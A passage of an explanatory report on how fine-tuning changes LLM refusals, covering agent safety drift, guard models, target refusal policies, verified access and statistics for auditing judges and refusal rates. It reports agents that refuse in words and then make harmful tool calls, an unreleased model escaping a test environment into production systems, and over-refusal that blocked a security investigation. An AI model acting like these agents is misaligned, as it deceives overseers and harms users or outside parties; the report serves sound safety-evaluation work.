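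| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

After training, Qwen2.5-7B refused more of the harmful web tasks but also completed four times as many of them as before. Judged by its refusal rate alone, the model would have seemed safer. Before training, it had often failed at these tasks without refusing them, so better web skills probably explain some of the increase in harm. Better skills can't easily explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B on code, where success on harmless tasks did not change and refusals nearly disappeared.

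Hahm and colleagues' remedy, PING, builds on the finding that the first words of a reply strongly influence whether a model refuses. Starting every reply of the fine-tuned Llama web agent with "I can't" made it refuse all the harmful tasks, but also cut completion of harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. The researchers therefore had another model propose 100 alternative openings and kept the one with the best combined score for refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones. Refusals of harmful tasks rose by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on code, while completion of harmless tasks fell by about 2. PING does not change the model's weights, but it requires control over the start of the reply, so with the closed models the researchers had to add text to the user's request instead.

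Some agents generate their own training tasks and update their weights on the results. Every self-trained model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe. Safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.8%. Several of the models started from pretrained versions, which have learned little refusal behaviour that self-training could remove.

General safety tests may not show which agents have become worse. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), models fine-tuned on different sets of agent data had similar drops in their scores on general tests such as TruthfulQA, but differed clearly in how they misbehaved as agents.

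### A claims-handling agent

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes an agent on 2,000 past motor claims. Each example shows a member of staff reading the form, checking the policy, comparing the repair invoice and issuing the payment. The insurer selected only claims marked "completed", because unfinished files looked like poor examples. This excluded every claim that staff had stopped because the invoice predated the accident, the customer had withdrawn, or a manager needed to approve the sum.

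All 2,000 examples now end in a payment. If the starting model pays at the last step with probability 0.8 and otherwise refers the claim to a person, the training penalty for that step is about 0.22. The penalty falls to 0.01 once the probability of paying reaches 0.99. The agent could reach that probability by learning to pay when the dates match or by learning to pay after the third step. Both habits fit the examples equally well because no example has dates that don't match. Adding the stopped claims, each ending in a referral, would increase the penalty for the second habit.

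The insurer could cause the same problem without any training by storing completed claims as memories, which would fit the pattern Zhao and colleagues found. A chat test might not reveal the problem in either case, because the agent may well answer no when asked whether to pay an invoice dated before the accident. During a real claim, the two dates appear in different documents, nobody asks about them, and in every earlier case the next step was a payment.

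### The gap between words and actions

A written refusal does not necessarily stop an agent. If the surrounding software does not treat the refusal as the end of the task, it will prompt the model for another step with the original request still in the input.

In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six objected in words, but four of them (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) then used their tools. In one run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times and then wrote code to remove the record. The researchers ran each model once on this task and counted any tool call as a failure, even one that only read a file. The experiment shows that agents can refuse and then act, but not how often they do.

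In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 17,420 runs set in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance. They looked for runs in which the agent made a forbidden tool call but ended with a refusal. Even when the system prompt told the agent to check that each action was authorised, they found 219 such runs, about 5% of the adversarial runs with that prompt. Because they scored the text after the last tool call, some of these agents may have opened confidential records and then declined to hand them over. That does less damage than exporting the records, but the agent has still read them. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, though the models attempted such calls just as often.

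Chat results can also fail to predict how a model handles the same request when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched chat and tool-use versions of harmful requests. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B each refused about three quarters of the requests in chat, but with tools, Qwen3-14B acted unsafely on 52% of the requests it had refused and Llama-3.1-70B on 23%. The tool versions named specific tools, so some of the difference between chat and tool results may come from the wording. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10%, but it seldom called a tool for a harmful request, and all the calls it did make for such requests were unsafe.

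Explicit safety instructions reduced Gemma-3-27B's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B's only from 63% to 39%. Gupta and colleagues also measured activity along the refusal direction in each model. This activity was weaker when tools were available in four of the five models, and weaker activity was associated with unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to the level seen in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by making the model call no tool at all. The refusal direction therefore seems to be only part of the cause.

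These were released models that no customer had fine-tuned, so an organisation can introduce the problem just by adding tools. However, training a model to refuse harmful requests in plain text can also affect how it uses tools. After Nawal and colleagues trained models this way, those that could still use their tools normally fetched fewer pages for harmful requests.

Harm can also build up over steps that each look acceptable. An agent might read customers' emails, save some notes and send a summary outside the company. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated office tasks and counted a violation in all 100 runs that involved research and communication, compared with 4% of system administration runs. Their labels reflected which tools and files the agent used but not what it wrote in emails. A properly anonymised summary could therefore count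 as a leak, so the 100% figure is probably too high.

### Guard models in a pipeline

A system of several specialised agents often includes a guard model, a classifier that checks requests before they reach the other agents. An organisation that fine-tunes its agents for insurance or medicine may fine-tune the guard as well. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, presented at a 2026 AAAI symposium, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues trained three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. Granite Guardian, a small guard from IBM, refused 85% of harmful prompts before the training and none afterwards.

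The test had only 20 prompts, so the guard went from 17 refusals to zero. That fall is too large to put down to chance, but it happened because all 20 replies were incoherent, not because the guard had started to approve harmful requests. WildGuard's refusals fell from 35% to 5%, while LlamaGuard-3's rose from 5% to 15%. The researchers counted refusals by keyword, which suits guard models poorly because they normally give a label such as "unsafe" instead of declining in a sentence. A separate test of WildGuard, with another model as judge, is more convincing. In that test, the share of harmful prompts that got through rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

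Alpaca also teaches a model to answer general requests, whereas an insurer would more likely train a guard on its own labelled examples, which might do less damage. Hossain and colleagues did not run a complete pipeline, and the effect of a broken guard would depend on the software around it. If the software blocks everything the guard has not labelled safe, the system stops and staff notice at once. If it blocks only what the guard labels unsafe, every request goes through and the system appears to work normally.

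## Choosing which default refusals a domain should change

Keeping every default refusal is the wrong goal for many organisations that adapt a model. Developers set these refusals for members of the public whom they can't identify, and some of the refusals obstruct people who work with poisons or malicious code. Other organisations need limits that the default doesn't include. The experiments so far mostly count a lost refusal as damage, which makes sense when a model trained on booking messages starts helping with malware, but not when the refusal was obstructing legitimate work.

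### Direction and intention

Adapting a model to a domain can make it answer more requests or decline more. Either change may be deliberate or accidental.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | A poisons unit's assistant gives toxicologists the lethal doses it used to withhold | A travel company's support model starts answering requests for malware |
| Stricter | A children's homework service declines to give betting tips | A model trained to refuse political propaganda also refuses harmless questions on other subjects |

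A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether adapting a model changed only the refusals it was meant to change. If the rate falls from 95% to 90%, the model may have started answering toxicologists' questions about lethal doses, as intended, or writing phishing emails, which nobody wanted. Developers can tell the difference only if they decide beforehand which refusals should change.

### A toxicologist, a security team and a children's service

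A toxicologist might ask for the lethal dose of a heart drug to decide whether a patient who has swallowed 20 tablets needs intensive care. A refusal would delay the decision, and a vague answer would not be much better. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe completion", which trains a model to be as helpful as its safety limits allow. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display and could be planning a party or building explosives. The approach works when a general answer is enough, but the toxicologist needs the exact dose.

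When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older model, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide for a toxicologist, most of whose sessions concern poisons. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules and cut the biology blocks by about 85%, but toxicology and virology stayed restricted. Anthropic had found in its own tests that the model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

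A security team trying to work out what malware in its own network does asks questions that read much like an attacker's. The safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes a coding session in which Claude Opus 5.5 stopped partway through an answer and a weaker model took over. The safeguards' classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a malware sample could presumably trigger them even if the analyst's question sounds innocent.

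A children's service has the opposite problem, because a general assistant's defaults suit adults. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) includes extra guidelines for products that serve minors, and an operator may well want to go further. But stricter refusals are not always safer, because a homework assistant that declined every question about sex would also turn away a child trying to describe abuse. It would do better to answer briefly and point the child to a helpline.

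### The case for fewer refusals in security work

Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models slow defenders down while attackers choose models with fewer restrictions. Bianco writes for Talos, the threat research group of Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in how security teams use AI.

The main example is an incident from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company lost time switching to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Bianco points out that most organisations could not have switched at short notice.

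One incident shows that refusals can delay an investigation, but not how often they do. Bianco advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse, and either to keep a second model ready or to use one that doesn't refuse. Monitoring and a fallback seem sensible for any security team. But the argument doesn't justify using a model that never refuses, since a team that needs malware explained doesn't need a model that would also help a colleague with extortion. Bianco also accepts that guardrails may be welcome for keeping agents in check.

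### Refusing only part of a topic

In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues at the AI company Multiverse Computing tried to change refusals more precisely. They argue that a model should refuse the harmful part of a topic and answer the rest. Their test case is politics, where they want a model to decline to write propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election.

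Researchers used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 manipulative political requests paired with refusals. The model wrote these refusals itself after being instructed to refuse, and the WildGuard classifier checked them. With one attempt per request, 19.88% of the requests produced no acceptable refusal. Dropping these might have removed the hardest examples, so the researchers retried with progressively stronger instructions until only 0.20% of requests lacked an acceptable refusal.

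After training on these refusals, the model declined 84.75% of manipulative political requests, up from 9.47%. Unsafe answers on three general sets of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the training covered only politics. However, the model refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, a problem that testing only harmful requests would not have revealed.

The researchers then added harmless requests to the training data and penalised the model for moving away from the starting model's responses to them. In one comparison, they added about 5,000 legitimate political requests, each written as a close counterpart to a manipulative one, and tested the resulting model on 1,539 new pairs of such requests. Refusals of the legitimate requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and refusals of the manipulative ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%.

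The model stopped refusing 443 legitimate requests and 64 manipulative ones. If both kinds were equally common, the change would be worthwhile unless answering a manipulative request did more than about seven times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. If only one request in 20 were manipulative, the threshold would be about 130 times. The share of manipulative requests and the harm from each kind of error differ between a civics tutor and a campaign office, which supports the researchers' view that the boundary is "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth".

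The method has been tested on only one topic and mostly on one model. WildGuard both screened the refusals used for training and scored refusals in the tests, so any systematic error it makes would affect both the training data and the test results.

### Making a model stricter for business use

In *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (December 2026), the AI data company Scale AI reported on training NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models to handle four risks from a taxonomy by NVIDIA and Microsoft. Like the Multiverse team, Scale AI paired dangerous or improper requests with similar legitimate ones.

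Scale tested Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for deliberate misuse on 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes. When the model reasoned before answering, training lowered its risk score from 25.8 to 15.3, where lower is better, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 8.0% to 12.5%. The first stage of training, on example answers, achieved nearly half of the improvement, lowering the risk score to 20.8 without adding refusals. A customer who minds refusals could reasonably stop after that stage.

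Scale also trained a second model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to decline profiling, which means sorting people by traits the model guesses, such as religion or national origin. A lender might want this, given how often the credit-risk assistant described earlier cited protected attributes. Training raised the share of 260 profiling requests that Bolt declined from 8% to 59%, and Bolt still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the same tasks. It declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas missing from its training data, one of them tenant screening. Bolt refused slightly more often on one test of harmless requests, but its bigger weakness is that it still failed to decline about four profiling requests in ten.

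The other two risks have less to do with refusal. Bolt ignored 93% of planted instructions designed to make it waste tokens, up from 47%. For overreliance, where users trust an answer too readily, Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time when it reasoned first and 37% when it didn't. The gap between those figures shows the effect of reasoning first, so it doesn't measure what the training added. Scale built the profiling and misuse tests as well as the training, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

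### Verified access

Fine-tuning a model to refuse less in one area can weaken refusals that nobody meant to change. Verified access avoids this because the provider checks who the customer is and then relaxes the safeguards around the model, without changing its weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presents two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

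The security team with malware in its network would apply for Defense Access, the lowest of three levels in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which covers malware analysis and incident response. The team must prove its identity, describe its work and meet security requirements such as multi-factor authentication. Red Team Access is for authorised attacks on systems and requires evidence of professional standing. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic generally retains participants' data to monitor for misuse. Work for outside clients needs separate approval.

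Verified access doesn't give defenders the final say that Bianco wants for them. Anthropic can withdraw access at its discretion, and warns that it may still block some requests from approved users. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, so applying during an attack is too late. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a similar scheme at OpenAI and reports that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. With a downloaded open-weight model, the modifier usually has nobody to apply to and has to make and check any change itself.

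### When other people bear the harm

The main objection to letting customers choose their own refusals is that a looser model benefits the customer but may harm outsiders. If a poisons unit loosens its assistant and an employee misuses it, the victim will probably be someone who had no part in the decision. Job applicants also have no say in whether a recruiter's model profiles them. Domino and Weedon (2026) make a broader argument in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that supports this objection. They argue that people choose which risks to name and measure, and that those choices determine whose harms get attention.

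One reply is that the provider doesn't represent the victims either, and has its own commercial reasons for granting or refusing access. The customer may also know far more about who is using the assistant and why. A hospital can limit access to toxicologists who sign in with staff accounts and can discipline anyone who misuses the assistant, whereas the provider mostly sees text. This is a good argument for letting the poisons unit change refusals, but a weak one for a public chatbot.

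Another option is to let customers make changes only above a fixed minimum. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, prohibits some things for every user and every use. A sensible minimum for other models might begin with the harms in the safety index introduced by Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index is limited to harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. A lender or a hospital has most to decide in those areas, so a minimum would settle only the easy cases.

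None of these replies gives the affected people a say in the decision. A reasonable compromise is to let the customer decide on changes that would mainly harm the customer itself, and to require approval from someone outside the project for changes that would harm others. The same applies to stricter settings, because a child whom a homework service refuses to help is also harmed.

### What to write down before training

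A target policy records these decisions before anyone trains the model. For the poisons unit it might contain the following entries, with invented figures.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Users and setting | Toxicologists on the unit, signed in with staff accounts |
| Change wanted | Give toxic and lethal doses for a named substance, with a source |
| Boundary | Answer "What dose is fatal for a 60 kg adult?"; decline requests to poison someone undetected |
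| Refusals to keep | All others, including malware, weapons and access to patients' records |
| Form of a refusal | Say what the assistant won't do and name the duty consultant |
| Required results | Answer 95% of legitimate dose questions; decline 98% of their harmful counterparts; lose no more than one point of refusal elsewhere |
| People at risk and approval | Possible poisoning victims; approval from the patient-safety lead, who is not on the project |
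| Method | Staff-only system prompt first; fine-tuning only if that fails |

The unit needs many such pairs to mark the boundary, including borderline ones, and should keep some out of the training data for testing. The policy must explicitly list the refusals to keep, because ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect them. It must also follow the provider's usage rules, which the hospital can't waive.

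An agent's refusal includes what it does after declining the task. hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, argues that when refusing, an agent should stop and tell the user, and never act against them, for example by locking them out of their own system. An agent's policy should therefore specify that once it declines a task, it makes no further tool calls for it.

The required results must cover both legitimate and harmful requests, or a model that refuses nearly everything could pass. The hospital should set these requirements before it sees any scores, because once a fine-tuned assistant is writing good answers for the toxicologists, the hospital will find it much easier to excuse a four-point drop in refusals elsewhere.

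## Testing and auditing an adapted model

Suppose the poisons unit has fine-tuned its assistant and wants to know whether it meets the target policy. Outside the unit's field, the policy allows the refusal rate for harmful requests to fall by at most one percentage point from the starting model's, so the unit has to test both models. If the adapted model refuses 92% of harmful requests, that could be more or less than the starting model refused.

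### Running both models on the same prompts

Before seeing any results, the unit fixes the policy, the test prompts and the scoring instructions, and checks that no test prompt appears in the training data. It then sends every prompt to both models with the same system prompt, documents, tools and sampling settings, and saves each answer with the model version and the date. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) warns that providers can update hosted models silently, after which nobody can reproduce an earlier result. Running both models on the same day is therefore safer than relying on old scores.

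If the unit has also added retrieval or tools, it should do a third run that tests the starting model inside the new system. Comparing this run with the plain starting model shows the effect of the documents and tools, and comparing it with the adapted model shows the effect of training. Without the third run, the unit might retrain a model when the problem is the document index.

The test settings should match those in actual use, including the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable token. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, which makes tests easy to repeat but can hide failures. Suppose the first word of an answer decides whether the model refuses, and in actual use the model opens with a refusal 70% of the time. At temperature zero it would refuse every time, so the test would miss the harmful answers that users would get 30%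 of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise and recommends asking each question several times instead.

Anyone testing a hosted model should check with the provider first, because sending hundreds of harmful prompts can look like misuse. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. Ten of their 440 test prompts asked for political persuasion, and they had to finish the tests without them.

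### Scoring the answers

The unit measures task performance on held-back dose questions, but a good score is weak evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests. When Seth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its score on medical exam questions fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

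The unit can start with public test sets to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal. The table gives the number of prompts that Seth and colleagues or Vishnubhotla and colleagues took from each set, except for the harmless XSTest prompts, where it gives the total number available.

| Test set | Prompts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | Refusal across 44 kinds of harmful request, from hate speech to unqualified advice |
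| HarmBench | 400 | Refusal of harmful requests, with or without attempts to get past the refusal |
| AdvBench | 520 | Refusal of blunt harmful instructions |
| BeaverTails-Eval | 700 | Safe handling of 14 kinds of risk |
| WildJailbreak | 500 | Refusal of harmful requests in disguise |
| AILuminate | 1,290 | Refusal across hazards listed by the industry group MLCommons |
| OR-Bench | 655 harmful, 1,320 harmless | Refusal and over-refusal, as two separate scores |
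| XSTest | 200 harmful, 250 harmless | Ability to tell dangerous requests from safe ones that sound similar |

Developers may have trained newer models on public prompts like these, so the poisons unit also needs prompts of its own. It has to write domain tests anyway, because general tests can miss domain failures. The credit-risk assistant's general refusal rate was a poor indicator of its fair-lending failures, and no public list includes prompts that test the poisons unit's boundary between a clinical dose question and a request to poison someone. Toxicologists should check whether the model's answers to these prompts are correct, as well as whether it refuses, since recommending the wrong antidote is also a safety failure.

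The marking scheme needs a label for answers that neither refuse nor comply. Seth and colleagues asked their clinical model how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record. The model repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements. It had stopped working properly on that question, so counting the answer as a refusal would misleadingly make the model look safe, and as compliance, dangerous.

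Models used as agents need to be tested with tools. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks, Agent-SafetyBench covers eight categories of risk, and Agent Security Bench focuses on attacks and defences. ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate the tools, so mistakes have no real consequences. An agent can refuse a request in its final message and still carry it out, so testers should score its tool calls as well as the message.

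### Testing for leaked training data

A leakage test checks whether the model reproduces private details from its training data. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on emails from the energy company Enron, repeating some of the emails that contained phone numbers more often than others. They then gave each model the text just before a phone number and counted a leak only if it produced the exact digits.

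The poisons unit could do something similar in a trial run. It might write 100 letters about invented patients, each with a random ten-digit reference number, and train the model on only 50 of them. The chance of guessing a given number is one in ten billion, so even one exact match would be strong evidence that the model had memorised the letter.

The other 50 letters allow a subtler check, called membership inference, which tests whether the model gives higher probabilities to text it trained on. Using LoRA doesn't prevent membership inference. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites an attack on LoRA models that compared them with the starting model and scored about 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

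*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points out that an average score can look harmless even if the model fully exposes a few patients' records. The unit should therefore check the worst records as well as the mean. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes the risk that arises because a model's weights can't enforce access permissions, so the unit should also run the test from the account with the fewest permissions.

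### Checking the judge

LLM judges apply their own safety standards, which may conflict with the policy. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a different safety definition. A judge might therefore keep labelling answers about lethal doses unsafe even after the unit has specified that toxicologists should get them, and so count the intended change as harm.

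The wording of a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the policies given to judges of agent behaviour without changing their meaning. This flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal variation, including some on clear-cut cases. A tester who rewords the instructions between testing the original model and testing the adapted one could mistake this effect for safety drift.

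Judges also seem to do worse in the fields where organisations most often adapt models. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges scored answers on violent or criminal subjects more reliably than answers in areas such as financial advice. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice answers unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all.

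High agreement can also be misleading. One judge's refusal labels matched across six languages 99.9% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was zero. Almost none of the answers were refusals, so a judge that labelled every answer "no refusal" would have had perfect agreement across languages.

People therefore need to label a random sample of answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include answers that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not misses. It provides two figures: sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of safe answers that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them to correct the judge's score. The standard correction is

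true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of the starting model's answers and 20% of the adapted model's. If it correctly flags 90% of harmful answers and passes 95% of safe ones, the corrected rates of harmful answers are 8.2% and 17.6%, so the rate has roughly doubled. But if the adapted model's clipped style causes the judge to pass only 85% of its safe answers, its corrected rate is 6.7%, which is below the starting model's and no longer suggests a loss of safety.

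*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses the same judge error rates for several models justify doing so. Those rates could realistically change after fine-tuning, because fine-tuned models often lose the apologetic style of the original. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. In the paper's own tests, which used deliberate attempts to get past refusals, four judges did little better than guessing on average. Judges may well be more accurate on the plain requests used in most before-and-after tests, but finding out requires people to check a sample.

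### Random seeds, temperature and small changes in training

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a safety score varies when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, using the same number of examples from each. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other chance details, and saved the model after each of five epochs. Including some further runs, they tested 150 fine-tuned versions on SORRY-Bench.

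Fine-tuning clearly raised harmful compliance in both models, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs carried out 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Someone comparing two training methods with one run each could easily mistake a nine-point gap like this for a real improvement.

Scores also varied when the researchers tested a single model five times at a temperature of 0.7, and generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. In one case, a fine-tuned Llama rebuked the user for asking it to insult Asian students, then produced racist abuse when given the same prompt again. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 increased average harmful compliance in the Llama models but made no clear difference in the Mistral ones.

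They also kept the questions in both datasets but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written. Training Llama on these answers did far less damage to its safety behaviour than training on the originals, so two datasets with identical questions can affect safety very differently.

Unlike both open models, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to protections that OpenAI had built into its service, but they couldn't tell whether those protections worked during training or when the model answered. A customer in the same position can measure how the whole service behaves but can't separate the effect of its own training data.

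Sampling can change a model's answer to the same prompt, so an organisation testing an adapted model should run each prompt several times. Retraining with a new random seed produces a different model, even on the same data. A poisons unit that retrains its model therefore can't assume that its earlier test results still apply.

### When test sets and judges disagree

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. They tried four LoRA settings for each pairing of model and dataset, and saved the model after each of five epochs. They tested these versions on 1,840 harmful prompts from several sources. They judged the answers mainly with Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe.

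Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, but the 1-billion-parameter Llama was less safe on average. It is unclear why harmfulness later fell.

Fraser and colleagues had seen no such recovery. Harmful compliance in their open models rose or stayed high with more training. The choice of judge may explain part of the disagreement. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench's judge, which measures compliance. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied that judge to the 1-billion-parameter Llama, compliance often rose between the first and last epochs while Llama Guard's harmfulness score fell. The model apparently carried out more requests, but its answers were less harmful. The two teams also used different learning rates, so the judges are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

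The choice of prompts could also reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was well below its starting harmfulness on SORRY-Bench but above it on a set of 500 prompts chosen for their clearly harmful intent. A modifier who used only one of these sets would have reported that the model had become safer or less safe, depending on the set.

Training Qwen3-4B on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 86.9% and its harmfulness score from 27.0% to 48.7%. But the model had learned to answer with a single letter, and it often did so even when asked for help with a crime. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe, although they couldn't help anyone commit a crime.

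An "unsafe" label does not always mean that a model gave harmful help. In another example, a test prompt describes a murder and asks how to destroy the evidence. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama gave advice on cleaning up, and Llama Guard labelled the response unsafe. After training on true-or-false questions, the model replied only "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled that unsafe as well.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a separate language model, so a high value can indicate incoherent answers. Reading 20 answers would also have exposed the single-letter answers within minutes. But neither check shows whether the model is safe at its actual job. To test that, the researchers suggest rewriting harmful prompts in the format of the task, so that a model trained on multiple choice has to choose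 between a harmful option and a safe one.

### Comparing two refusal rates

Suppose the poisons unit sends 300 harmful prompts to both models, and the starting model refuses 270 of them (90%) while the adapted model refuses 255 (85%). If the two results came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the five-point drop would be

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 300 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 300) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the drop, from −0.3 to 10.3 points. It includes zero, so the unit might conclude that the drop could be chance.

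But both models answered the same 300 prompts, and treating the results as separate ignores this. Suppose 20 prompts flipped from refusal to compliance and five flipped the other way. The other 275 gave the same result both times and contain no evidence of a difference between the models. If training had made no difference overall, flips in each direction would be equally likely. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

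z = (20 − 5) / √(20 + 5) = 3

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and a value of 3 or more about 0.3%. An exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama, gives 0.4%. Miller's formula for paired results puts the 95% interval for the drop at 1.8 to 8.2 points. The refusal rates are the same as before, but there is now good evidence of a loss.

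Whether the drop is statistically significant depends on how many prompts flipped in each direction, which can't be worked out from the two refusal rates alone. If 40 prompts had flipped to compliance and 25 to refusal, the drop would still be five points, but z would be about 1.9, just below the usual threshold. Testers should therefore keep the label for every prompt and publish both flip counts.

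This calculation treats the prompts as independent. If the unit made its 300 prompts by wording each of 100 requests in three ways, the three versions of a request will tend to succeed or fail together, and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage.

Running each prompt several times reduces the noise that sampling adds to a model's score. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

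Finding no significant loss doesn't show that the loss is small. The unit's policy allows a loss of one point. If training caused no loss and the same share of prompts flipped, the unit would need about 3,200 prompts for its interval to extend only one point either way. With 300 prompts, it can detect a large loss but can't confirm that the loss is within the limit.

### What an auditor can learn from different kinds of access

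An outside auditor often gets less access than the team that trained the model. Black-box access lets an auditor only send prompts and read the outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect the weights and activations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses "outside-the-box" for access to training data, code and documents. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs and other records of the system in use, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for access to the model itself that falls between black-box and white-box.

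| What the auditor has | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the model behaves on the prompts tried | Behaviour on other prompts, and the cause of any change |
| Logs, system prompt, document index and tool records | What the system did in real use, and whether a document or tool contributed | How training changed the model |
| Weights of both models | Where the model changed, and often which subjects the change concerns | Which examples caused it |
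| Training records | Personal data, missing refusals and one-sided outcomes in the examples | Whether the model learned from them |

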